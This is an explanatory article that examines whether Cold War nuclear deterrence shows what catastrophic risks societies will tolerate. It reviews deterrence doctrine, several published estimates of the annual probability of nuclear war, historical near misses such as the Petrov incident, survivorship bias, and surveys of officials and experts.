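# Cold War nuclear war risk as evidence of what societies will tolerate

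## The argument that nuclear deterrence shows what risks people accept

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union both relied on it during the Cold War. From the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the two countries and their allies lived with some chance of a nuclear war between them. The danger was publicly known, and both sides kept their arsenals anyway. Some people conclude that societies will tolerate a catastrophic risk of about that size, and that it can therefore serve as a known benchmark for judging whether other risks are acceptable. A few writers on artificial intelligence have applied this reasoning to AI. The argument has several steps, which need quite different kinds of evidence.

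### How deterrence worked

A country that relies on deterrence needs the means to do unacceptable damage in return for an attack, and the attacker has to believe that it would. It does not have to be able to stop the attack. Steward (2017) sets out this basic theory in *Assessing the Uncertainty of Nuclear Deterrence*, a research paper for the US Air War College. Robert McNamara, then the US Secretary of Defense, gave the standard official version in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech (McNamara, 1967). He said that American policy rested on an "assured-destruction capability", the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an aggressor even after absorbing a surprise attack. He wanted no rival to have a "first-strike capability", the power to destroy the other side's retaliatory forces so that it could not strike back.

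Pentagon officials defined "unacceptable" damage as the destruction of 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian, which publishes the US State Department's official record. Their analysts calculated that 100 one-megaton warheads (each with the explosive force of a million tons of TNT), delivered after a Soviet attack, would kill about 37 million people, or 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Doubling the number of warheads raised the figures to 21 and 72 percent, and each additional warhead after that added less and less.

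The actual arsenals were far larger than 100 or 200 warheads. McNamara said in 1967 that the forces on alert alone carried more than 2,200 weapons. The whole US stockpile peaked that year at 31,255 warheads, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). The comparison is somewhat unfair, since many of the 31,255 were short-range weapons and planners had to assume that a surprise attack would destroy part of the force, but the gap is still very wide. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945-2013* (2013) estimates that all countries together had built some 125,000 warheads since 1945, about 97 percent of them American or Soviet and Russian.

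The United States and the Soviet Union were not equally exposed at first. From 1957 to 1963, a small, secret body called the Net Evaluation Subcommittee reported each year to the president on what a nuclear war would do to both sides. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) collects the declassified summaries. In the subcommittee's 1958 scenario, a Soviet attack with 553 weapons killed 50 million of 179 million Americans, and the American reply killed 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within a month. The subcommittee still judged that the "balance of strength" afterwards would favor the United States, and it reached a similar verdict in 1962. In 1963 it concluded instead that neither country could come through a full exchange without very severe damage, even if the United States struck first. President Kennedy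 concluded that the two sides had reached a "nuclear stalemate".

Military analysts had expected this. In December 1960 a Pentagon study group concluded that attacking Soviet weapons first could not reliably keep the damage to the United States within acceptable limits. The group expected each side to be able to keep a retaliatory force that the other could not neutralize without a major technological breakthrough, according to another *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian. This was largely because of the number of weapons and how they were based. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 missile launchers underground, another 656 on submarines that spent most of their time hidden at sea, and about 600 bombers, some 40 percent of them on high alert. The Soviet Union also acquired land-based missiles, sea-based missiles and bombers. The defense analyst James Scouras explains in *Framing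 the Questions* that neither side could be confident of destroying all three of the other's forces at once.

### Why the risk could not be zero

When the subcommittee's director, General Leon Johnson, briefed the National Security Council on the 1963 findings, he said that nuclear war was now impossible "if rational men control governments". Secretary of State Dean Rusk doubted it, arguing that if each side believed that neither would use its weapons, one of them would be tempted to push the other past its limit. Stalemate makes a deliberate all-out attack senseless, but it can also make smaller provocations look safe, and these can escalate.

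Johnson's condition is also demanding. Steward points out that deterrence needs the leaders of nuclear states to stay rational at all times, have correct information and avoid catastrophic mistakes. Deterrence with conventional weapons has often failed. Weaker countries started more than a third of the major conflicts of the twentieth century, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor is the obvious example. Nuclear weapons seem to deter better. Steward finds that nuclear-armed states took part in about a fifth of the world's wars after 1946 but fought on opposing sides only once, in the short Kargil War between India and Pakistan.

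War could also start without anyone choosing it. Scouras argues that the accidents, misunderstandings and false alarms of the Cold War were more likely to lead to nuclear use (the detonation of at least one weapon outside a test) than any leader's calculation that using the weapons would be advantageous. With better warning systems, the United States could expect about 25 minutes' notice of an attack by the 1970s. That was enough time to launch its missiles before the Soviet ones landed, but it also made it possible to launch them in response to a false alarm.

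Deterrence also made use of the danger of unintended war. A threat to destroy the Soviet Union over, say, West Berlin was hard to believe, because carrying it out would have brought the destruction of the United States. The economist Thomas Schelling saw that a government could more believably threaten to start something that might get out of hand. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The blog Arms Control Wonk (2017) quotes his list of where the chance comes from, which includes accident, third parties and "imperfection in the machinery of decision", and concludes that the possible loss of control is part of the design. If so, a government that removed every chance of unintended war would also have weakened some of its own threats.

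Strategists disagreed about whether to defend the population against nuclear attack. Herman Kahn wanted the United States to be able to win a nuclear war, which in Steward's reading calls for active defenses. Schelling replied that a rival who saw such defenses going up might strike before they were finished. His view prevailed in Washington, so the United States deliberately left its own cities largely open to attack. People who think deterrence works well still acknowledge some risk. Defense Priorities, for example, an American think tank that regards mutual deterrence as durable, describes the chance of nuclear war as usually low but never zero.

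### Annual probability and how it accumulates

A statement about likelihood means little without a period of time attached. The usual unit is the annual probability, the chance that an event happens within one year. Call it *p*. The chance of getting through one year without a war is then 1 − *p*. If the risk stays the same from year to year, and one year's luck does not affect the next, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one war in that time is whatever is left:

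$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The engineer Martin Hellman estimates a risk of about 1 percent a year in Scouras's *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*. At 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding war throughout the 42 years from 1949 to 1991 is 0.99 to the 42nd power, or about 66 percent, so the chance of at least one war is about 34 percent. Adding up the 42 annual risks gives 42 percent, which is too high because it counts histories with two or more wars more than once. With any constant annual risk, however small, the chance of at least one war approaches 100 percent over a long enough period.

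The same sum shows why the absence of a war proves little about the risk. At 1 percent a year, the chance of getting through those 42 years without a war was still about two in three. Steward makes the same point with a simple statistical model, finding that the record so far is consistent with an average of one war between nuclear rivals every hundred years.

A constant yearly risk is a simplification. The danger was greater than in an ordinary year in October 1962, when Kennedy put the odds of the Soviets going to war over Cuba at between one in three and even. When the risk varies, the chance of surviving the whole period is the product of each year's chance of survival, and a few days of crisis can account for most of the total risk. A single crisis with a one-in-three chance of war adds about as much risk as all 42 years at 1 percent. So "1 percent a year" may describe a steady risk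 or the average of long calm stretches and a few dangerous weeks, and people might well feel differently about the two.

The figure must also refer to a specific event. "Nuclear use" covers both one weapon going off at sea and a full-scale nuclear war, in which the major powers use a large part of their arsenals. Scouras warns against multiplying likelihood by consequences to get a single number for nuclear war, because a remote chance of an enormous disaster and a high chance of a limited one call for different policies.

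### Tolerated and accepted risk

A society tolerates a risk if it goes on bearing it, whether or not it approves, but people accept a risk only if they knowingly agree to bear it for what they get in return. Someone who lives beside a chemical plant because they cannot afford to move tolerates the risk of an explosion, while a neighbor who studied the safety record and took the house for its low price has accepted it. An observer who knew only where they live could not tell which of them had accepted the risk.

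British regulators drew a related but slightly different distinction. The Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) begins from the statement that "tolerability" does not mean "acceptability". It defines tolerating a risk as living with it to secure certain benefits, trusting that someone is controlling it properly, and continuing to reduce it where possible. Accepting a risk means taking it more or less as it stands. Even toleration, the weaker of the two terms, therefore involves more than enduring a risk, since it requires a benefit and some confidence in those in charge.

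The Cold War argument infers what risks people find acceptable from what they do rather than what they say. Economists call this method revealed preference. The engineer Chauncey Starr applied it to technology in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969). He reasoned that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and accidental death through trial, error and correction, so accident statistics would show where the balance lay. Starr also applied it to a war. Critics have attacked the method on several grounds. One difficulty in applying it to nuclear deterrence is that a full-scale nuclear war would leave little room for correction.

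### The premises

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. The risk of nuclear war during the Cold War was large.
2. People knew about it.
3. They could have refused it.
4. They bore it anyway.
5. Therefore a similar risk from another technology is acceptable.

Evidence on whether the risk was large comes from calculation, expert judgment and the history of near misses, which are incidents that could have led to nuclear use but did not. The case studies in Scouras's volume include twelve episodes in which leaders used nuclear weapons or may have considered using them, and thirteen close calls with an accidental or unauthorized detonation.

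Speeches, published documents and opinion polls are the evidence for what the public knew. In his *Address to the UN General Assembly*, Kennedy (1961) said that everyone lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles, which could be brought down at any moment by "accident or miscalculation or by madness". The assured-destruction figures were also public, because McNamara used them in his yearly statements to Congress, but the Net Evaluation Subcommittee's death tolls stayed secret for decades. Kennedy gave no odds in his speech, so a listener could learn that the danger existed without knowing whether it was 0.1% or 10% a year. Officials were better placed to judge the risk, and the safety limits they set for their own weapons are evidence of what they knew and were prepared to allow.

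The hardest of these questions to settle is whether anyone could have refused the risk. The answer depends on what disarmament offers were available, whether much smaller arsenals would have deterred just as well, and who had a say. Soviet citizens had no free vote on the matter, and Americans seldom voted on this question alone.

People lived with the risk of nuclear war while the weapons stayed in place, but their governments also tried to reduce it. Scouras attributes arms control, from the hotline between Washington and Moscow to the treaties limiting missiles, mainly to fear of nuclear war. Governments that keep negotiating to reduce a risk have not accepted it as it stands. Two former Pentagon officials, Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, later wrote that the president, Congress and "apparently" the general public had accepted the assured-destruction standard. That standard set how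 much damage to threaten the Soviet Union with, not a yearly chance of war that Americans had agreed to live under.

The conclusion also depends on two assumptions missing from the list. The first is that people who bear a risk find it acceptable, and the second is that accepting the risk from nuclear weapons means accepting a similar risk from another technology. The two risks may be "similar" only in probability, and differ in the harm, the benefits and the people who make the choice. The Health and Safety Executive cautioned that the same numerical risk from two hazards need not mean the same thing to everyone, partly because people have more choice about some hazards than others.

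The main objection, which also concerns choice, is that the risk of nuclear war was at least partly compelled, because giving up nuclear weapons would have exposed a society to attack or coercion by a nuclear-armed rival. Kennedy said as much in the same 1961 speech, describing the United States as "compelled against our will to rearm". He also said of the three years in which the country had held back from nuclear testing that "we accepted those risks", meaning the risks of restraint. On this view, societies chose between two dangers, and their choice shows only which one they thought was worse. Similarly, a person who jumps from a burning building has not revealed how long a fall they find acceptable. Soviet leaders could likewise cite the American arsenal as their reason for keeping their own weapons.

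## Calculated estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war

The argument's first premise is that the risk of nuclear war was large, and using that risk as a benchmark requires a figure for it. Analysts estimate most risks by counting past events. Road crashes kill about 1.25 million people a year out of 7.6 billion, so the average person's yearly risk of dying in one is about 1 in 6,000. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) use this example in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* to explain why counting does not work for nuclear war. The only nuclear war so far was in 1945, when one country had the weapons, so nobody could retaliate in kind. Analysts have therefore either worked out which levels of risk the years without a nuclear war rule out, or divided the path to war into steps and estimated how likely each one is.

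### What decades without a nuclear war prove

If a constant yearly risk *p* puts the chance of *n* years without a war, (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, below 5 percent, a statistician can reject that value of *p* with 95 percent confidence, because such a long peace would have been too unlikely. The largest value that passes the test is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is used because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) applied the test to the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and got an upper limit of 8 percent a year. For the 42 years from 1949 to 1991, the limit is about 7 percent.

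Years without a nuclear war only weakly limit estimates of the yearly risk. It takes 300 such years to bring the upper limit down to 1 percent, and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 percent. There is no lower limit, since the record is also consistent with a risk of zero. The Cold War's peaceful end is good evidence against a risk of 10 percent a year, but it can't distinguish 1 percent from 0.01 percent, so any narrower estimate needs other evidence.

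### Hellman's chain of events

Martin Hellman, whose estimate of about 1 percent a year came up earlier, is a Stanford engineer who helped invent public key cryptography. In *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), he set out to estimate how often deterrence would fail. He believed nobody had done this before, though a few academics had modeled parts of the problem in the 1980s. He borrowed his method from reactor safety, where engineers estimate the chance of disasters that have never happened. They multiply the chances of the smaller failures that would lead to the disaster.

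To keep the job manageable, Hellman looked at only one route to war, a crisis over Cuba. He explains the steps in a course handout, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*:

| Step | Estimate | Basis | Yearly probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something happens that could start a crisis over Cuba | 3 times in 50 years | History | 6% |
| It turns into a major crisis | 1 in 3 | History | 2% |
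| Someone uses a nuclear weapon | 10–50% | Judgment | 0.2–1% |
| The war becomes full-scale | 10–50% | Judgment | 0.02–0.5% |

The three initiating events were the American deployment of missiles in Turkey from 1961, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the later American plan for missile defenses in Eastern Europe. Only the first led to a major crisis.

Baum and colleagues object that Hellman should have used ranges for the first two steps as well, because with slightly different luck there might have been one initiating event or five. But the number of initiating events cancels out. Three events in 50 years, with one in three leading to a crisis, gives one crisis in 50 years, and so does five events with one in five leading to a crisis. The uncertainty in these two steps comes from there having been only one crisis. If crises occur at random, one in 50 years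 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.05 to 11 percent a year.

For the third step Hellman had no historical data, so he used the opinions of people who had taken part in the Cuban missile crisis, which ranged from about 1 percent to 50 percent. He dropped the lowest ones because those advisers had not known that Soviet forces around Cuba had nuclear torpedoes and battlefield nuclear weapons. That is a reasonable argument, but keeping the 1 percent figure would cut the bottom of his range tenfold, to 0.02 percent a year for nuclear use and 0.002 percent for full-scale war.

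The fourth step, by contrast, may make the estimate too low. Hellman thought Kennedy, who had given some of the highest odds, probably meant full-scale war. If so, the 0.2 to 1 percent already refers to full-scale war and should not be multiplied again. Hellman says he multiplied it anyway to avoid looking alarmist.

Hellman calls the final range of 0.02 to 0.5 percent a lower bound, since it leaves out Berlin, false alarms and every other route to war. It is a lower bound only if his estimates for the steps he did include are about right, and two of the four are judgments. A modern nuclear power plant has a yearly chance of catastrophic failure below 0.0001 percent, so by his estimate living with deterrence was as risky as living among 200 to 5,000 such plants. Contrary to the benchmark argument, he takes this as evidence that society was bearing far more risk from nuclear weapons than it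 tolerates elsewhere, and that it had not noticed.

### From the chain to 1 percent a year

Hellman later preferred a simpler argument. He made it in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA* (Hellman, 2020), written for a study that Congress had ordered from the US National Academies. He then presented it to a wider audience in *An existential discussion* (Hellman and Cerf, 2021), an exchange with the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf. There, he starts with two extreme estimates. A risk of 1 percent a day is clearly too high, because war would then be almost certain within a year, and a risk of one in a million a year is clearly too low, because deterrence could then last about a million years.

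Hellman rejects 10 percent a year because the chance of getting through 60 years without a nuclear war would then be less than 1 in 500. He also rejects 0.1 percent, at which current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a war would be expected. Judging by the past, he thinks those years would include about ten crises as serious as the Cuban missile crisis and a hundred lesser ones, and he doesn't believe deterrence would hold through them all. That leaves 1 percent as the nearest power of ten, by which he means roughly 0.3 to 3 percent.

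The top end of this range comes from the record, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*n* rule, while the bottom end depends almost entirely on how dangerous a Cuban-sized crisis is. In a later paper, Hellman (2022) put the chance that such a crisis would end in full-scale war above 10 percent. At 10 percent each, ten crises in 1,000 years would have about a two-in-three chance of producing at least one war. But at 1 percent each, they would add only about 0.01 percent a year to the risk, and the bottom end of 0.1 percent would look too high. So the simpler argument still depends on the judgment at the third step of the original chain.

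Hellman argues for trusting that judgment because near misses contain information. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, his chapter in Scouras's volume, he compares each year to the toss of a coin that has always come up tails. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, that is evidence of how it is weighted. He also compares the risk to that of the Concorde, which had no fatal accidents until the crash of July 2000. Before then, its tires had failed at 10 to 100 times the rate of other airliners' tires, and more than a tenth of those failures had punctured a fuel tank. Anyone who had studied these incidents could have seen the danger. Hellman acknowledges that the analogy is limited, because a tire either bursts or doesn't, while crises vary in degree and it is often hard to say which of two was more dangerous.

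Cerf agreed that the risk was unacceptable but saw no need for a number, because he felt that any positive risk of a global nuclear exchange was unacceptable. He also argued that most people find mathematical arguments confusing, that someone can always twist an estimate to support the conclusion they want, and that critics would dispute any alarming figure. He thought that examples of sheer luck were more persuasive, as was Hellman's image of a man in an explosive vest who sits down next to you and explains that other people hold the buttons.

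Hellman replied that informed people can't settle their disagreements with words alone. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of defense, expected the United States to need nuclear deterrence "more or less in perpetuity", while McNamara came to believe that it would eventually destroy nations. A rough estimate gives them a figure to debate, and it helps in choosing between options that all carry some risk. A reform that would be reckless if the existing risk were 0.0001 percent a year might be well worth trying if it were 1 percent. Cerf's approach may be better for persuading the public, but it doesn't help anyone use the Cold War as a benchmark, because a risk described only as "unacceptable" can't be compared with the risk of another technology.

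### War started by a false alarm

Barrett and colleagues modeled a different route to nuclear war, in which one country mistakenly concludes that it is under attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. They used the American warning procedure and assumed that the Soviet and Russian one was similar. When a sensor reports a possible missile, officers hold a Missile Display Conference. If a second type of sensor seems to confirm the report, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. A high-confidence warning then leads to a Missile Attack Conference, at which the president decides whether to launch.

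Between 1977 and 1983 the United States held 43 to 255 conferences of the first kind each year, and either none or two of the second. It is not known to have ever held a Missile Attack Conference. The closest equivalent was in Russia in 1995, when a scientific rocket launched from Norway looked like a missile launched from an American submarine and the warning reached President Yeltsin.

The yearly risk in the model is roughly the number of false alarms a year, times the chance that an alarm reaches the leader, times the chance that the leader launches. Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input from a range of values. When they assumed that leaders might believe a false alarm even in calm periods, the average result was 2 percent a year and the median 0.9 percent, with 90 percent of the results between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would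 believe one only during a crisis, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

The last input, the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm, is the most doubtful. No leader has ever done so, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one who had been asked to consider it. They began by treating every launch probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then updated on that one case, which gave an average launch probability of one in three. This figure mostly reflects the lack of evidence, and they say that the shortcomings of their method may be most obvious here. They used the same method to estimate the chance that a false alarm reaches the leader. As a result, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk, because with fewer alarms on record, the estimated chance that each one reaches the leader is higher.

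The results are probably more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the total risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, for example, leaders would have more time to decide, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent. Even if the absolute figures are wrong, this change would probably help. Barrett later wrote in a paper for RAND, an American research organization, that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk of inadvertent war.

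### How close the near misses came

Baum and colleagues compiled what may be the largest list of incidents that could have led to nuclear war, with 60 entries sorted into 14 scenarios. They chose not to estimate a probability, which would have required judging how close each incident came to war, a question on which historians disagree. They cite Lewis and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that many incidents came quite close, and Tertrais, who argued in 2017 that none since the Second World War had.

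False alarms in 1979 and 1980 illustrate the disagreement. In 1979, screens at the American warning center inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. The same display went to the Pentagon and to the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Baum and colleagues repeat the usual explanation, that a technician had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The political scientist Scott Sagan found instead that simulated attack data from a software test had somehow crossed over to the live displays. Officers recognized the alarm as false, and it never led to a Missile Attack Conference. In 1980, a faulty computer chip caused two more false alarms, and bomber crews prepared for takeoff.

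In the second case, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was in charge of the night shift at a warning bunker south of Moscow on September 26, 1983, when his satellite system reported five American missiles on their way. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, which broke with standard procedure because he had no hard evidence. He later explained that the system was new, that an American attack with only five missiles made no sense, and that he had "a funny feeling in my gut". The satellite system had misidentified sunlight as missiles.

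Analysts agree on these facts but classify the incident very differently. Barrett and colleagues treat it as roughly equivalent to a Threat Assessment Conference that went no further, which puts it two decisions away from war. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, counts it as the only mishap in 66 years that a warning system mistook for an attack. He reasons that Soviet technology and procedures had failed, and that only Petrov's departure from the rules kept the mistake from reaching his superiors. Even so, Lundgren estimates only a 30 percent chance of war if it had reached them, since they would still have had to believe the warning and choose to retaliate.

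That classification has a large effect on Lundgren's estimate. He scored mishaps by how easily someone might take them for an attack. An ordinary mishap counted as half a unit in calm times and one unit in a crisis, while a false missile warning counted as five. His total came to 100 units, partly because he assumed that there were as many Soviet mishaps as American ones. He began with a 10 percent chance of a mistake per unit, held as weakly as if he had seen half a mistake in five units, and then added the record of one mistake in 100:

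$$\frac{0.5+1}{5+100} \approx 1.4\%$$

With this figure, the chance that a mishap would have caused a nuclear war at some point in the Cold War was 35 percent, or 15 percent without the Petrov incident. More than half of the estimated danger from mishaps therefore comes from that one incident, in which the officer on duty made the right decision.

Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise that simulated a nuclear attack in November 1983, matters much less to the result. Soviet leaders already feared an American first strike, and some accounts say they suspected the exercise was cover for one. The Soviets moved leaders to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert, but Baum and colleagues say it is still unclear how worried they were or how close they came to attacking. Lundgren assumed the worst and gave an 80 percent chance of war if the Soviets had mistaken the exercise for an attack. Leaving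 the exercise out lowers his estimate only from 35 percent to 33, because his model also treats a mishap that nobody mistook for an attack as evidence that such mistakes are rare.

### How far the estimates agree

Lundgren combined the risk of war from mishaps with the risk that a crisis would lead directly to war. He estimated the crisis risk by averaging Kennedy's odds with the 1 percent given by Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy. The total was 44 percent for the 44 years of Cold War that he counted, or 1.3 percent a year. He then added the chance of a conventional world war turning nuclear, and allowed for the possibility of a major crisis in the later years, when warning systems left the least time to think. This raised the total to 61 percent, or 2.1 percent a year. Changing all his assumptions by a factor of two lowered the 44 percent to 7 percent when the changes were optimistic and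 raised it to 91 percent when they were pessimistic.

Graves (2019), in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, based his estimate on only the 1962 crisis and the 1983 false alarm. He estimated that such incidents happen once every 57 years on average and that each has roughly a 30 to 60 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. He put the chance of war in 40 years at 11 percent. This seems too low, since his inputs imply a risk of about 0.8 percent a year, or 27 percent in 40 years.

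| Source | What it covers | Yearly probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a crisis over Cuba | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war from any cause | 0.3–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Launch after a false alarm, in calm or crisis | Median 0.9%, average 2% |
| Barrett and colleagues | Launch after a false alarm, in crisis only | Median 0.3%, average 1% |
| Lundgren | Nuclear war from crises and mishaps | 1.3% |
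| Lundgren | The same, plus conventional war and worse luck | 2.1% |
| Graves | Nuclear war from incidents like those of 1962 and 1983 | 0.3% as published, 0.8% from the inputs |

Most of these figures are within a factor of about three of 1 percent, but their agreement counts for less because they share inputs. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, while Hellman, Lundgren and Graves all used Kennedy's odds. All of them relied on the Cuban missile crisis. The estimates also refer to different events, and the average for false alarms alone is higher than Hellman's central figure for all causes. The political scientist Andrew Bennett concludes that close calls can help set a lower bound on the risk, but that case studies cannot give a precise estimate. "About 1 percent a year" is a fair summary of the calculations if readers understand that the true figure could easily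 be several times higher or ten times lower.

Apart from some work in the 1980s on false alarms, these estimates all appeared after the Soviet Union dissolved. People during the Cold War therefore could not have looked up the 1 percent figure and decided to accept that risk.

### Survivorship bias

All of these estimates use the absence of nuclear war since 1945 as evidence, which may be biased. Baum and colleagues point out that a large enough war would have left few people, or none, to study the question. Anyone able to study it will therefore tend to find a peaceful past, even if peace was unlikely, so the actual risk may have been higher than the record suggests. Lundgren, for example, lowers his starting estimate for the Cuban missile crisis from 21 to 11.5 percent because it ended without a war, but does not correct for the possibility that he could not have observed a war if one had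 happened.

The size of this bias depends on how many people a war would kill. Imagine 100 versions of the Cold War, 50 of which end in nuclear war. If each war kills 80 percent of humanity, as Lundgren supposes might happen in a nuclear winter, then 83 percent of the people alive afterwards live in a peaceful version, although only half of the versions were peaceful. If each war kills 300 million of 3.9 billion people, the share is 52 percent and the bias almost vanishes.

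Smaller events are also largely free of the problem, because billions of people would have survived a single weapon fired at sea, or a limited exchange in one region, to record it. Nothing of the kind has happened since 1945, which is fairly direct evidence that nuclear use was not very frequent. It is weaker evidence about full-scale war, particularly war started by a false alarm, which might go straight to a massive launch.

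Some philosophers doubt that any correction is needed. In an example from John Leslie, a man faces a firing squad and every shot misses. He could not have observed any other outcome, but he could still sensibly conclude that the marksmen probably meant to miss. By the same reasoning, survivors of the Cold War can treat their survival as some evidence that the risk was low. The 3/*n* rule then needs no correction and gives an upper limit of about 7 percent a year for the Cold War. If a correction is needed, even that limit is too low for the deadliest wars.

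## What officials and experts judged the risk to be

The calculated estimates came too late to influence anyone during the Cold War, but some officials and analysts put numbers on the risk at the time, from about 10 percent a year in 1953 to 0.1 percent or less in 1983. These figures rested on judgment, which the analysts knew was unreliable. RAND's *Outline of a Study for the Plans Analysis Section*, a planning note about choosing weapons, warns that even broad judgments of the likelihood of war are hazardous. But any choice of weapons already involves a crude judgment of this kind, and stating that judgment openly at least makes it possible to improve it.

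### Figures from the Cold War

*War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (ajj, 2022) compiles figures it describes as public US government estimates. They come from documents with quite different purposes, and some look more like working assumptions than estimates.

The highest estimate, 10 percent a year, is from Jack Hirshleifer, a RAND economist who published an article on war damage insurance in an economics journal in May 1953. Pricing such insurance requires a probability of war, because a fair premium equals the chance of a loss times its size. At 10 percent a year, the owner of a $10,000 house that a war would certainly destroy should pay $1,000 a year. Hirshleifer may have meant the figure as a sincere forecast or as a round number for the sake of argument. It also dates from a tense time, before the Korean War ended that July, and ajj likens its assumptions to those behind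 later estimates for years of heightened risk. It would be a mistake to read it as RAND's view of the whole Cold War.

The most useful figures from the period are in *The Case for Civil Defense*, a 1972 report by Jack Greene of the Army's Office of Civil Defense, which was responsible for protecting the population in a nuclear war. As ajj gives them, they are:

| Group | Median, per year | Mean, per year |
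|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs of Staff, 1970 | 0.5% | 1% |
| Office of Civil Defense, 1970 | 1% | 2% |
| RAND, early 1960s | 1% (a "consensus") | not given |

The 1970 figures probably come from polls of individuals and are not the official position of either body, because they include medians and means, which summarize several people's answers. In both groups the mean is twice the median, which happens when most people give low figures and a few give much higher ones. For example, if nine people say 0.5 percent and a tenth says 5.5 percent, the median is 0.5 percent and the mean is 1 percent.

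It is less clear who made these estimates. ajj traces the numbers from the Joint Chiefs, the heads of the American armed services, to the second *Post-Nuclear Attack Study*. An interagency group had written the first because the Joint Chiefs wanted to know what military and civilian operations could continue after a massive nuclear exchange, so it took the war as given. If the second study had a similar purpose, the likelihood of war was a side question, and the people who answered it may have known more about damage and recovery than about Soviet intentions. The Office of Civil Defense had a reason to prefer high figures, because shelters are easier to justify if war is likely. Still, these look like real estimates, and they show that some officials in 1970 thought the risk was about as high as Hellman later calculated.

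The lowest figure, one in 1,000 a year or less, comes from a planning guide that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) issued in 1983. It probably isn't an estimate, because ajj cites a page of definitions in the guide as well as the pages on the hazard, and "or less" suggests the bottom grade of a rating scale. If so, FEMA classed nuclear attack as unlikely without working out how unlikely it was. The rating also looks low for 1983, the year of Petrov's false alarm and Able Archer. FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996) gave no number in its description of the nuclear threat and called an organized attack on the United States "unlikely".

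The economist Richard Zeckhauser recalls in *Economics of Catastrophes* (1996) that many opinion leaders put the chance of a war killing tens of millions at around 1 percent a year, while many experts on nuclear weapons had always put it well below the common perception. He was writing after the Cold War, so hindsight may have affected his recollection. But his account suggests that a well-informed person outside government could have come across the 1 percent figure and also heard from specialists that it was too high.

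### Estimates since the Cold War

The later official figures that ajj collects are mostly lower but no easier to interpret. One of them, a 0.24 percent annual chance of an attack by another state, is ajj's own calculation from Coast Guard estimates, and the Coast Guard never published it. The Coast Guard put the chance of a transfer of a weapon of mass destruction at 5 percent a year. On its risk index, it gave such a transfer 34,220 points and an attack by another state 1,647 points, with both in the same band of consequences. ajj multiplied the 5 percent by the ratio of the attack's score to the transfer's.

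Lloyd's, the London insurance market, published an annual probability of one in 910, or 0.11 percent, for a war in which bombing destroys every principal city in the United States, Russia and China. Lloyd's noted that it did not insure against a third world war, so it did not risk losing money on a wrong estimate. That risk is usually why insurers' estimates deserve some respect.

Individual judgments can also change quickly. James Stavridis, a retired American admiral, put the risk at 10 percent in late 2017, when the United States and North Korea were threatening each other, compared with 1 percent a year earlier. A tenfold change within a year is reasonable if the danger comes mostly from crises, but it means that an official's estimate depends heavily on when it was made.

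ajj also tries to infer what the government believed from what it did. American spending on strategic forces, the number of warheads and several similar measures have fallen to between 5 and 20 percent of their Cold War levels, and ajj treats this as the government's implicit judgment of how far the risk has fallen. This is revealed preference again, applied to beliefs this time, and it is not very convincing. The size of an arsenal also depends on budgets, treaties and technology. A government might even cut its arsenal because it thinks that large arsenals are dangerous, in which case fewer weapons would be a sign of more concern about the risk.

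### Surveys of experts

The best-known survey is *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, which the office of US Senator Richard Lugar published in 2005. In it, 79 specialists estimated the probability of an attack involving a nuclear explosion somewhere in the world in the next ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, with a mean of 29 percent, or 3.4 percent a year if the risk is constant. The question covered terrorist bombs as well as wars between states, so the result is weak evidence of the chance of a war between the United States and Russia.

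Lugar's office highlighted the mean, but Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, objects that the survey's main finding should have been the lack of any consensus. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers vary, was about 26 percentage points. Scouras adds that only 18 of the 79 respondents gave the most common answer, between 1 and 9 percent, so at least 61 must have been wrong, whatever the true probability was. Another cluster answered 50 to 59 percent. Some of them may have had an argument for even odds, while others may just have meant that they did not know. There is no way to tell, because the survey report gave no information about reasoning, assumptions or uncertainty.

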